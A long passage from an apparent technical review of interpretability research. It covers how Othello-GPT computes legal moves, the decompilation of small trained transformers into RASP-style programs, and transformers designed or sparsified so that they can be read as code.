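Once the network has computed the state of the board, it has to identify the legal moves. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each defined by the move's square and the direction and number of the trapped discs. Each square a player can move to has 15 to 18 of these patterns.

The study treated each neuron as a yes-or-no test for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Over 60,000 positions, 610 neurons had an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 is 1 if a neuron is active exactly when one of its patterns is present.) Neurons above this threshold in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 percent of the patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including all neurons raised the coverage to 90.6 percent.

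Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percent on average, and changed that of other moves by 0.03 percent. The effect is specific to that move but small, probably because other neurons support the same move. In layer 7, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15 percent on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons help even out the probabilities, since every legal move is equally likely in random games.

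Singh and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the interim report, automated the search for rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. The trees explained more than 70 percent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas setting those neurons to their averages greatly reduced its accuracy. This is better evidence for the rules than switching neurons off, because the network had to use the trees' outputs to predict moves.

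Singh and colleagues also tested individual patterns. For each square, they picked two patterns that make the move legal, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off all the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other. For the 48 squares outside the middle 4×4 block, the move fell below a tenth of its original probability in 34 percent of cases with the pattern whose neurons were off, and in 8 percent with the other. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them in about two thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also contribute. The results were worse for the 12 squares next to the centre.

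Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied transcoder latents instead of neurons, in a smaller network trained on a 6×6 board. Decision trees described 58.1 percent of the latents in the first layer almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99), but only 1.8 percent in the last. Some of the simple rules affect the output. When Zhang swapped the latents representing "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18", the probability of the one move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05 percent to 14.1 percent. Zhang ran all of these interventions on a single game.

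### A failed test of flipping rules

In *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model*, Maar (2025) tested whether single neurons also carry out the flips, and found some promising examples. One neuron in layer 1 seemed to respond when a player moved to F5, G6 or H7 and trapped a diagonal line of discs that ended at C2.

He then defined a full set of rules, each specifying the disc at the far end of the line, a direction, and the number of discs to flip, from one to six. Using 10,000 games, he assigned a neuron to a rule if the neuron's average activation was clearly higher when the rule applied. For a given move, he kept the neurons assigned to the rules that applied and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. If the neurons implemented the rules, the network should still have flipped the right discs.

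Replacing only the neurons without a rule gave no better a result than replacing every neuron, except in later layers, where so many neurons had a rule that few were replaced. Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. He notes that he tested only one kind of rule, used a loose criterion for assigning neurons, and may have had a bug in his code.

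"Mild" also seems right for another reason. His rules are the exact flipping rules of Othello, which depend on who owns each disc. The rule for column 4 isn't one of them, because it only checks whether squares are occupied. If most of the network's rules are rough in this way, and others correct their mistakes, then keeping only the neurons that match exact rules would fail even though the network consists of local rules. The experiment still counts against the simplest version of the idea, in which each flip has its own neuron.

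Maar had more success with the attention layers. Most heads attend only to moves by one of the two players, with weights that hardly depend on the game and shrink for older moves. He proposed that the heads copy each square's colour from earlier positions, giving extra weight to moves that flipped the square. In one example, the network represented D3 as white before the attention layer of layer 1. Its representation from three moves earlier included a flip of D3 to black, and the attention layer changed D3 back to black. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the real attention layers on the colour of 82 percent of occupied squares, and on up to 97 percent for some layers, positions and squares. He regards it as a rough approximation.

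### When a list of rules counts as an algorithm

One reader replied to Lin and colleagues that a list of local rules may be exactly what an algorithm looks like when it runs in parallel. Binary addition is a good example. The program that MIPS extracted passes a carry from digit to digit, but a circuit with a few layers can compute all the carries at once. There is a carry into digit $i$ if, for some lower digit $j$, both numbers have a 1 at $j$ and at least one of them has a 1 at every digit between $j$ and $i$:

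$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i} \Big( p_j \wedge q_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i} (p_k \vee q_k) \Big).$$

For ten-digit numbers, this gives 45 conditions. Someone who found them one by one in a network might well call them a bag of heuristics, even though a two-line loop can print them all.

The reader took this idea from circuit complexity, where each circuit handles inputs of only one size. Theorists call a family of circuits uniform if a single program can generate the circuit for each size. By analogy, if a short program could generate Othello-GPT's rules, the rules might amount to a crisp algorithm.

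Another reader doubted that the network could have used a method that took less computation. Suppose the board after move 10 is complete at the end of layer 5. The network can use it to compute the board after move 11 in layer 6 and the board after move 12 in layer 7, but then no layers are left. So it has to compute the current board from earlier boards that are only partly worked out. One way to do this is to use rules that are usually right and correct the errors later. The colour copying that Maar found fits this account well, since it combines unfinished estimates from several earlier moves.

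The same reader pointed out that even a network that implemented the legal-move rule perfectly would need separate machinery for each square. A program can call the same function for every square, but Othello-GPT stores the whole board in one vector and has to check all the squares in a single pass. This weakens the argument from the pattern neurons, because one would expect to find them whether the network had learned a bag of heuristics or the general rule.

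The claim that no other method takes less computation is harder to assess. It rests on people failing to think of an alternative, and the reader admitted to not having thought about it for long. One could test it by training deeper or narrower networks and checking whether they learn fewer or more exact rules. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes work even on an Othello-GPT with one layer, so a network needs very little depth to compute a rough version of the board, but this doesn't show how many rules it needs to compute an exact one.

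### Predicting rules that nobody has looked at

Any finite list has a program that prints it, so the argument about generators needs a stricter test. The generator should be much shorter than the list, and someone who wrote it after studying only some of the rules should be able to use it to predict the others. For addition, one could also check whether the generator gives the right circuit for longer numbers, but Othello-GPT has only one board size.

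Some parts of the network are easy to predict. Lin and colleagues found that each square outside the centre seems to have exactly one neuron in layer 0 that is active when a player has just moved there, so someone who had seen a few of these neurons could have predicted the rest.

The legal-move patterns also have a short generator:

```python
for square in squares:
    for step in DIRECTIONS:
        for n in range(1, 7):
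            if on_board(square + (n + 1)*step):
                add_pattern(square, step, n)
```

Here `n` is the number of opposing discs in the line. The loops try 3,072 combinations, of which 1,036 fit on the board, the number Lin and colleagues give. Of these, 76 would make a move to a central square legal. Those squares are never empty, so the network does not need these patterns, and 960 remain. The coverage of 90.6 percent corresponds to 939 patterns. If none of those is for a move to a central square, the network has a fairly accurate neuron for 98 percent of the remaining 960.

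This generator predicts which patterns the network detects. A faithful program would also need to capture things the generator doesn't predict: which patterns share a neuron, how strongly each neuron contributes, and why the interventions worked less well near the centre.

The rule for column 4 is a harder case. Lin and colleagues note that it doesn't carry over when shifted across the board. The shifted rule would be poor in most columns. In column 6, for instance, it would also have to check D6, which starts out empty, so a generator would have to take the starting position into account. A generator should also predict three counterparts of the rule, one on each of the other edges, because the starting position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either diagonal, and random play favours no side. Finding these counterparts, with the same mistakes about colour, would be good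 evidence for a generator. If the network handles the other edges with quite different rules, those rules would have to be listed separately. Singh and colleagues published a tool that finds neurons matching a given pattern, which could help with the search.

Maar's experiment comes closest to such a test for flips, because his rules also come from a short loop over squares, directions and lengths. The rules did not describe the neurons well enough to reproduce the flips, so this loop fails as a generator, though a generator of rougher rules might succeed.

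The probes that read the board use 192 directions, one for each state of each square. Lee and colleagues rebuilt these from a vector for each square, a vector for each state, and a shared rule for combining them. Their version used 42 percent fewer numbers and still read the board with 99 percent accuracy, while a general-purpose compression of the same size reached 85 percent. The square vectors partly reflect the layout of the board, since about 60 percent of their nearest neighbours belong to adjacent squares. But the method had access to every square during training, so the result shows that the directions can be compressed without testing whether they can be predicted for a square the method hasn't seen. Lee and colleagues also describe only how to read the board, and do not claim that the network computes it in this way.

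## Decompiling ordinarily trained transformers into RASP

Huang and colleagues first write out a whole network as a program that computes the same function, however long that program gets. They then delete and simplify as much of it as they can while keeping most of the network's predictions. Researchers who looked for rules in Othello-GPT worked in the opposite direction, starting with individual neurons and trying to build up to a program. Huang and colleagues use small GPT-2-style transformers, each trained in the standard way on a single task, such as sorting numbers or checking brackets.

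### An exact translation

The target language is a dialect called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), whose variables hold a vector at every position. Programs start with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold one-hot vectors for the symbol at each position and for the position itself. `select` returns real-valued scores instead of the ones and zeros of the original RASP, and `aggregate` turns these scores into weights the way an attention head does. Elementwise operations may use any function. The `project` operation converts variables into scores for the possible outputs.

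An attention head in the first layer shows how the translation works. The residual stream at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the one-hot vectors for the token and the position, and the columns of $E$ and $P$ are the directions that the network assigns to them. If the matrices $Q$ and $K$ produce the head's queries and keys, its score for source position $j$ is

$$(E t_i + P p_i)^{\top} Q^{\top} K\, (E t_j + P p_j).$$

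Multiplying this out gives four terms. One is $t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}Q^{\top}KE)\,t_j$, and the other three involve positions. The product in parentheses is a table with one row and one column per symbol, and each entry is the attention score from one symbol to another. Each of the four terms becomes a `select` line with its own table. The head then averages `token` and `pos` with the resulting weights, creating two new variables that later layers can use in the same way. MLP layers are nonlinear, so the translation can't multiply them out and instead keeps each one whole as an elementwise operation.

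Layer normalization is an obstacle to this translation. Before every layer, GPT-2 subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so how strongly a layer responds to one variable depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a constant, which makes the step linear. The translation is exact only if this replacement leaves the outputs unchanged. In trained networks, the outputs stay approximately the same at best, so they tune the constants for each network and check whether the replacement preserves its predictions.

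### Overlapping directions in token coordinates

The tables have as many rows and columns as there are symbols or positions, regardless of the residual stream's dimension. Rotating the stream changes $E$, $Q$ and $K$ but not $E^{\top}Q^{\top}KE$. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually needed a formula for every dimension, so they grew with the network's width, and the individual formulas had no clear meaning.

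The same change of coordinates deals with overlap. Take the triangle from the toy networks, with three tokens stored in two dimensions at 120 degrees to each other, and suppose a head compares them directly, so that $Q^{\top}K$ is the identity. The table is then

$$E^{\top}E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It gives the exact score for every pair of tokens. The interference remains in the entries of −0.5, but getting a correct program doesn't require separating it from the signal. If the interference doesn't affect the predictions, a later step can remove it.

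This avoids superposition only because the embedding matrices list the directions, so an investigator can read them from the weights instead of searching for them, as a sparse autoencoder must. The output of an MLP layer has no such list. If that output passed through attention into another MLP layer, the program could contain a variable expressed in the network's own unlabeled dimensions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but report that it never occurred in their experiments.

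The number of lines in the program depends only on the number of layers and heads. In a model with four heads per layer, attention turns each variable into five, the original and one average per head. Splitting each MLP layer into a separate function for every variable then doubles the number of variables, so it grows from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 over four layers. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables. The fourth layer therefore needs $4 \times 2{,}000^2$, or 16 million, `select` lines, which are nearly all of the 16,201,616 lines in the four-layer program for finding the most frequent character.

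### Deleting all but three lines

To prune a program, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection in the network. Closing a gate replaces whatever passes through it with a learned constant, the same at every position. Training adjusts the gates and constants to keep the pruned network's predictions close to the original's, with a penalty for each open gate. To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, they first prune connections between whole heads and layers, each of which stands for many lines, and expand only the connections that remain. Repeating this with different penalties gives programs of different lengths, and they keep the shortest with a match accuracy of at least 90 percent.

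They then try to replace the remaining tables and MLP functions with named primitives from a small library. The primitive `k==q` selects positions where the key equals the query, and `k==q-1` selects the previous position. For MLP functions, the library includes an operation that keeps only the largest entry of a vector. They accept a primitive for a table if the program retains 95 percent of the match accuracy it had after pruning. They train any tables still left a little further, with penalties that push the entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers.

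For the most frequent character, the result is essentially this:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

With no selector, the first line gives every position the same weight, so `a1` holds the share of each symbol in the input. For the string "obro" with a marker at either end, the share of o is 1/3 and the shares of b, r and the two markers are 1/6 each. The second line ignores the markers and scores each letter by its share, so the answer is o. The one-layer and four-layer networks both reduce to this program, which matches them on at least 99 percent of inputs. When Huang and colleagues trained ten one-layer networks from different random starts, pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks gave the same program.

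MIPS failed on the similar Majority tasks in recurrent networks because it had to turn hidden states into bits or integers before looking for a formula. D-RASP has averages built in, so it can express the fractions directly.

### Matching brackets by comparing frequencies

Frequencies are also enough for a task that one would normally solve by counting. The strings in this task consist of opening brackets, written `a`, and closing brackets, written `b`. Every bracket must have a partner, and at most four may be open at once. At each position, the network has to output every symbol that could come next, including the end marker. The extracted program is:

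```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line again computes shares, this time of the start marker, `a` and `b`. The second line is an MLP. Huang and colleagues fed it sample inputs and found that it allows

- `a` if $f_a - f_b < 4 f_{\text{start}}$,
- `b` if $f_a > f_b$,
- the end marker if $f_a = f_b$.

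There is exactly one start marker, so after $n$ brackets its share is $1/(n+1)$, which the network can use as a unit. Multiplying the first condition by $n+1$ gives "fewer than four brackets are open".

| Brackets so far | $f_{\text{start}}$ | $f_a$ | $f_b$ | $f_a - f_b$ | $4f_{\text{start}}$ | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | `a`, end |
| `a` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | `a`, `b` |
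| `aaaa` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 | `b` |
| `aaaab` | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | `a`, `b` |
| `aaaabbbb` | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0 | 4/9 | `a`, end |

A finite-state machine for this language needs only five states, one for each number of open brackets from 0 to 4 (plus one for invalid strings). But clustering the values of `a1` would not find those states. With no brackets open, `a1` is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) after two brackets and about (0.01, 0.50, 0.50) after a hundred, a distance of 0.40. After a hundred brackets, the points for zero and four open brackets are only 0.03 apart. Clusters would therefore reflect the length of the string much more than the depth of nesting. For valid strings of up to 150 brackets, `a1` takes 374 different values, and a table with a state for each value would keep growing as the strings got longer.

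Dividing $f_a - f_b$ by $f_{\text{start}}$ gives the depth exactly, so a reader who knows to do this can recover the five states. But the program works without them, and its comparisons between real numbers are easy to read because there are only three quantities, each with an obvious meaning.

The comparisons get harder as strings get longer, because the smallest possible nonzero difference between $f_a$ and $f_b$ is $1/(n+1)$, which is less than 0.007 after 149 brackets. The network was right on all test strings of up to 100 symbols and on 98.3 percent of those with 101 to 150, which fits this account.

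The programs for other depths are messier. The networks for depths 2 and 12 give `a` and `b` unequal weights and have to compensate for this later. In the 14-line program for depth 12, one MLP function lowers the score of `a` after a single opening bracket, even though `a` is allowed there, and a second function raises it again.

### Length generalization and short programs

Huang and colleagues expected to decompile only some networks. In 2024, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had conjectured that transformers trained on tasks with a short RASP program achieve length generalization, meaning that they stay correct on inputs longer than any in training. If these networks succeed because they follow a short program, it should be possible to extract that program. Networks that fail on longer inputs may have learned a computation that has no short description.

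To test this, Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and evaluated them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that did best on the longer inputs and counted it as generalizing if it got at least 90 percent of the longest inputs right.

| Tasks | Generalized | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
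| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The eight algorithmic successes are finding the most frequent character, the same task with only zeros and ones, a task that interleaves three versions of the binary one, sorting, counting up from one number to another, and three kinds of copying. The three failures are copying strings with many repeated symbols, parity, and binary addition. Michaud and colleagues had extracted correct programs for parity and binary addition from recurrent networks, but the transformers used here had not learned those tasks properly. The addition network got only half of the sums right even at the lengths it was trained on.

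Comparisons within a task are better evidence, because they rule out the explanation that some tasks are harder to decompile. For copying lists without repeats, the method worked on a two-layer network that scored 99.1 percent on the longest inputs. It failed on a four-layer network that was perfect at the trained lengths but got none of the longest inputs right, and on earlier versions of the two-layer network, including one that scored 81 percent on the longest inputs.

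The pattern is less consistent among networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Huang and colleagues trained ten such networks for each of the eight tasks. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, all ten generalized, but the method worked on only seven. For the interleaved task, none of the ten reached 90 percent on the longest inputs, yet the method worked on two. Despite these exceptions, length generalization is still a good predictor of whether the method works.

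Some of the nine successes on formal languages are also very easy. The program for the language that contains only strings of ones is `prediction = sigmoid(bias)`, which doesn't use the input. For two others, the current symbol alone determines what may follow, so the program is one small table and needs no attention.

The theory behind the conjecture also has gaps. The precise version of the conjecture uses C-RASP, a RASP dialect that counts symbols and compares the counts. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP, with rounded values and no access to positions, computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the framework based on C-RASP the most predictive one known. But according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the framework's guarantees assume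 an idealized model of learning in which networks trained on longer and longer inputs converge to one algorithm.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for C-RASP in general, no computable formula gives how long training inputs must be for a model to generalize to longer ones. A bound does exist for a fragment that corresponds to fixed-precision transformers, but it is exponential. So even a task with a short program may require training inputs much longer than 50 symbols.

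The length of a network's program also depends on the RASP dialect. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) proves that C-RASP needs exponentially many counting operations for a task that involves looking up an item by its content, whereas softmax attention can do such lookups directly. A network could therefore have a short program in D-RASP but only an extremely long one in C-RASP.

### Short programs with large tables

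The program for copying a list without repeats comes closest to ordinary code, because every operation in it has a name. Leaving out the special treatment of markers, its main steps are:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
```

The first two lines store the previous token at every position. The other two lines find the position whose previous token equals the current one and fetch the token there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, it fetches 6, because 6 comes after 23 in the list. Interpretability researchers call this pattern an induction head, and they had found it in language models years earlier.

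Most of the other programs are less explicit. Across all published programs, named primitives replaced 34 percent of the `select` operations, 30 percent of the `project` operations and 19 percent of the MLP functions. A person has to interpret the rest by reading tables as heatmaps or studying sample inputs and outputs of the MLP functions.

In the five-line sorting program, for example, the first line contains a table of scores for every pair of 150 numbers. The table has at least 22,500 entries, but its pattern is easy to describe. Each number's highest scores are for numbers slightly larger than itself, so after writing 4 the network finds the next number in order. If no larger number exists, the attention spreads out over the input, and an MLP function converts this spread-out attention into the end marker. The textbook RASP program instead counts how many tokens belong before each one.

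One nine-line copying program contains a table with more than 16.7 million entries, more than the number of lines in the four-layer program before pruning. The program combines three neighbouring symbols from an alphabet of 16 into one variable with at least 4,096 values, then uses the table to compare every combination with every other. People can still summarize the table as a rule that matches two of the three symbols. An earlier checkpoint of the network did the same job with two separate, much smaller comparisons and about the same accuracy.

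A short program can also leave the central step unexplained. For strings with an even number of `a`s, the five-line program fetches the start marker's position and passes it and the current position to an MLP function. The function must check whether the distance between them is even, which is the whole task. Huang and colleagues could see from its outputs that it does this, but the program doesn't show how. The network might have memorized the positions, or it might use waves, as the modular addition networks do. The bracket program has the same limitation, since its second line is still the network's own MLP. The three inequalities summarize how that MLP behaved on sample inputs.

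The last round of simplification can also reduce faithfulness. Huang and colleagues apply their 90 percent standard to pruning, and the later steps only have to preserve most of the match accuracy that remains. One program for the interleaved task fell from 92 to 80 percent, and one for counting up fell from 94 to 86. Other networks trained on the same two tasks gave programs that stayed above 90 percent, so the count of eight tasks does not change. The further training of leftover tables could also reduce faithfulness, because it uses the loss for the original task, which rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the network. On average, though, match accuracy did not fall during these steps and ended at 95 percent.

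### Entangled networks or a limited method

Huang and colleagues take the failures on non-generalizing networks as a sign that those networks have more entangled mechanisms, and two experiments support this view. In one, they kept the original layer normalization and only pruned connections. Most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90 percent, so the linear replacement for layer normalization was not the only obstacle.

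The other experiment addresses a problem with the main comparison, which requires a program to reproduce the network's outputs on inputs of up to 150 symbols. At some of those lengths, a non-generalizing network gives wrong and perhaps erratic answers, which alone could make it look entangled. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but did badly on the longest inputs, and compared outputs only up to length 50. Three of the six could then be decompiled. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero once normalization was linear. So behaviour on long inputs explains about half of these failures, and only the other half suggest a complicated mechanism at lengths where the networks were almost perfect.

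The five languages on which networks generalized but the method failed are harder to explain as entanglement. In all five, the method failed when Huang and colleagues made layer normalization linear. One is nested brackets with a maximum depth of three. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, so the task clearly has a short program. The depth-three network may have learned something more complicated, but it may also have used the division in layer normalization as a step in a simple algorithm. The method would miss such an algorithm because it replaces that division with a constant scaling before it extracts a program.

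Another of the five failures fits the theory better. C-RASP can't express the language, which requires remembering the most recent occurrence of certain symbols. The network scored 100 percent on the longest test strings, but Huang and colleagues suspect this was because they had not designed especially difficult ones. The network may therefore not have learned a general solution.

A control experiment would help separate the two explanations by measuring how often the method fails to find the program in networks that use layer normalization and are known to follow a short program. Without that failure rate, a single failed decompilation is only weak evidence that a network is entangled.

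### Prospects for language models

Huang and colleagues think that a whole language model probably can't be decompiled into a short RASP program, because its training data requires grammar, factual knowledge and many other abilities. They think language models may still contain short subprograms for particular tasks, mainly because induction heads carry out the same steps as the program for copying a list. They leave the search for such subprograms to future work.

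The method faces some practical obstacles. It assumes that the network adds a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, but newer language models typically encode positions in other ways. The tables would also be enormous, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single table of scores between tokens would have 2.5 billion entries.

Overlapping directions would probably also become a problem again, because language models rely partly on features that their MLP layers compute, and an investigator would first have to search for the directions of those features.

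## Networks trained so that they can be converted

A network can be designed so that each variable has a known place before training begins, which removes the need to search for the variables afterward. Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Programs (2023) are designed this way, and a script can print them as Python code after training. Later designs relax some of the constraints.

### One slot for each variable

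In a Transformer Program, each head or MLP appends its output to the residual stream as a new variable instead of adding it to the existing contents. Most variables are categorical, each using $k$ dimensions to represent $k$ possible values. An attention head has three switches that select the variables it uses as query, key and value. It also has a table that gives the matching key for each query. At each position, the head copies the value from the nearest match, though some heads count the matches instead. An MLP reads two variables and acts as a lookup table.

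Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, but a switch is either on or off, so during training each switch holds a mixture of its options. A *temperature* controls how even the mixture is. Suppose a head can read either of two variables, which have scores of 1 and 0. Leaving aside the random noise used in training, the head reads 58 percent of the first variable and 42 percent of the second at a temperature of 3. At 0.01, it reads almost entirely from the first. Lee and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over each training run. After training, a script keeps only the largest option in each mixture.

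On inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens, Friedman and colleagues found programs that were more than 99 percent accurate on five of seven tasks, including sorting and reversing a string. The lowest accuracy was 75.7 percent, for listing symbols in order of frequency. Accuracy fell as inputs and vocabularies grew, and in the hardest setting the programs were over 50 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary transformer.

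These figures measure accuracy on single output tokens, which can greatly overstate how well a program works. When Lee and colleagues trained Transformer Programs to add one- or two-digit numbers, the best one got 75.1 percent of the tokens right but only 2.7 percent of the complete sums. Using different training examples, a larger network and a changed training schedule raised accuracy on complete sums to 76.3 percent.

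Friedman and colleagues blame the training more than the constraints, because they could write perfect programs by hand for many tasks on which training failed to find one. The move from mixtures of options to single choices is one place where training fails. In one of Lee and colleagues' addition runs, the network got 90.5 percent of the sums right while its switches still mixed options. The program extracted then, by keeping only the largest option in each switch, got 14.2 percent right, and continuing the training until the choices were discrete gave 56.1 percent. The network had evidently been computing with the mixtures, which the extraction discarded.

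The programs are also long. A sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined had about 300 lines and used many heuristics, even though the network had no overlapping variables. For example, one head looks for a 1 when filling the first two places and for a 4 when filling the next four. If it finds the number, that number becomes a more likely output in those places.

Lee and colleagues studied programs of more than 2,000 lines that list symbols by frequency. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but one program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to how the program scored candidates for second place. The program correctly counted four 4s. Without that count, 3 would have beaten 4 by 15.9 to 15.8. But the program multiplied the count by a learned weight for each candidate, which took 8.6 from the score of 3 and only 1.4 from the score of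 4, so it chose 4 again. This fully explains one wrong answer, but Lee and colleagues did not recover the program's general method.

### Numbers instead of categories

Lookup tables are a clumsy way to do arithmetic, because they list every case. In Zhang and colleagues' Discrete Transformer, each variable is a single number. The residual stream at a position is a list $h$ of numbers, and each component appends one more. A component that needs two inputs selects them by

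$$u = S(W_{\text{read}}, \tau)\,h,$$

where $W_{\text{read}}$ holds learned scores and $S$ turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. As the temperature $\tau$ falls from 10 to 0.1, each row approaches a single 1 among zeros, so the component ends up reading exactly two variables.

Attention only copies numbers between positions. A head compares one variable at the receiving position with one at each source position, taking into account the distance between the positions. It then selects a single source and copies a number from it unchanged. Small MLPs with two inputs and one output do all the nonlinear arithmetic. The answer is a weighted sum of everything in the list.

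To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues run the trained network on sample inputs and check whether each head always fetches from the same distance back, or always fetches the largest or smallest recent value. For each small MLP, they use symbolic regression to find a formula that fits its recorded inputs and outputs. They then work backwards from the answer, replacing each variable with its definition and ignoring variables with very small weights.

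One task asks for the parity of the last two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. With `x` for the current bit and `y` for the previous one, the extracted program amounts to:

```python
m = 3.57*(y - 0.41)*(x - 0.41) - 0.61
answer = -0.56*m + 0.17*x + 0.17*y
```

(The original fetches the previous bit twice and splits its weight between the copies.) Multiplying this out gives $0.99x + 0.99y - 2.00xy + 0.01$, which Zhang and colleagues simplify to

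$$x + y - 2xy.$$

The formula is correct on all four possible inputs.

| $x$ | $y$ | $x + y - 2xy$ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

But $|x - y|$ and $(x-y)^2$ also give these answers, and the small MLP never receives any other inputs, so the data fit all of these formulas equally well. An MLP made of ReLU neurons computes a piecewise linear function, which cannot equal a product everywhere. The multiplication in the program therefore describes the MLP's output on bits, but not how its neurons compute that output. Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of difference, describing their aim as recovering an abstract program, in contrast to the faithful translation that Transformer Programs provide.

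### Twenty exact tasks and five continuous ones

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The extracted programs scored 1.00 on 20 of them. The exceptions were binary addition (0.99), balanced brackets (0.98), division by 3 (0.67) and motion in a magnetic field (0.02).

These results extend program extraction to a kind of transformer, but they don't improve on MIPS, the earlier method for recurrent networks. MIPS had solved 21 of the 24 tasks in the comparison, including binary addition. The other three were among the 30 tasks that MIPS failed to solve, and the Discrete Transformer solved none of them exactly. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks, such as recognizing palindromes, whose rules the symbolic regression could not express.

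The main advance is on five tasks with real-valued quantities, which MIPS cannot handle. They include an exponential moving average, the height of a falling object and a damped oscillator. The typical error ranged from 0.0000004 for the moving average to 0.009 for the falling object. An exponential moving average is a leaky sum, so its states form no clusters, but a method that fits formulas directly to the numbers doesn't need them.

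One feature of the set-up makes some of the tasks easier. When an answer depends on the whole history, the network receives its earlier answers along with the inputs. For a mass on a spring, it learned

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t,$$

which reads the two previous answers. It therefore had to find only a single step of the calculation, whereas the recurrent networks that MIPS decompiled had to learn how to store the state as well.

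Zhang and colleagues say that they deliberately gave up expressive power in this design to make it more readable. Each head fetches one number and each MLP combines two, so a network can gather information from many positions only layer by layer. A computation that draws on the whole input may need more layers as the input gets longer. By contrast, the D-RASP program for finding the most frequent character needs only one averaging step, because ordinary attention can average over all positions at once. Zhang and colleagues had to allow this kind of attention again to handle a running average.

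Limiting each MLP to two input variables can also make training harder. With this limit, a small two-layer network failed to compute the parity of the last three bits, but it succeeded when its MLPs could read three variables. Two inputs should have been enough, since the network could combine two bits in the first layer and add the third in the second, but training apparently did not find that solution.

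### Most of the weights set to zero

A less strict approach keeps the usual transformer design and removes connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many dimensions.

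To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still performed well. At the same level of task performance, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

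The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections and is close to a program. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies the second neuron's sign to the end of the string.

Another circuit uses a continuous quantity to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the result with a threshold. One opening bracket among 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05, but two among 100 give only 0.02, so no fixed threshold can separate flat lists from nested ones at every length. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.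 This successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for their account of the circuit than a good fit on the original task. The bracket-matching network decompiled into D-RASP avoids the problem by comparing its averages with the start marker's share of the tokens, which shrinks at the same rate.

The description works less well for harder tasks, where each concept is still spread across several neurons that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues also concede that replacing deleted parts with their average activation, as they did, is an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) cites a post that also raises doubts about faithfulness, titled "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

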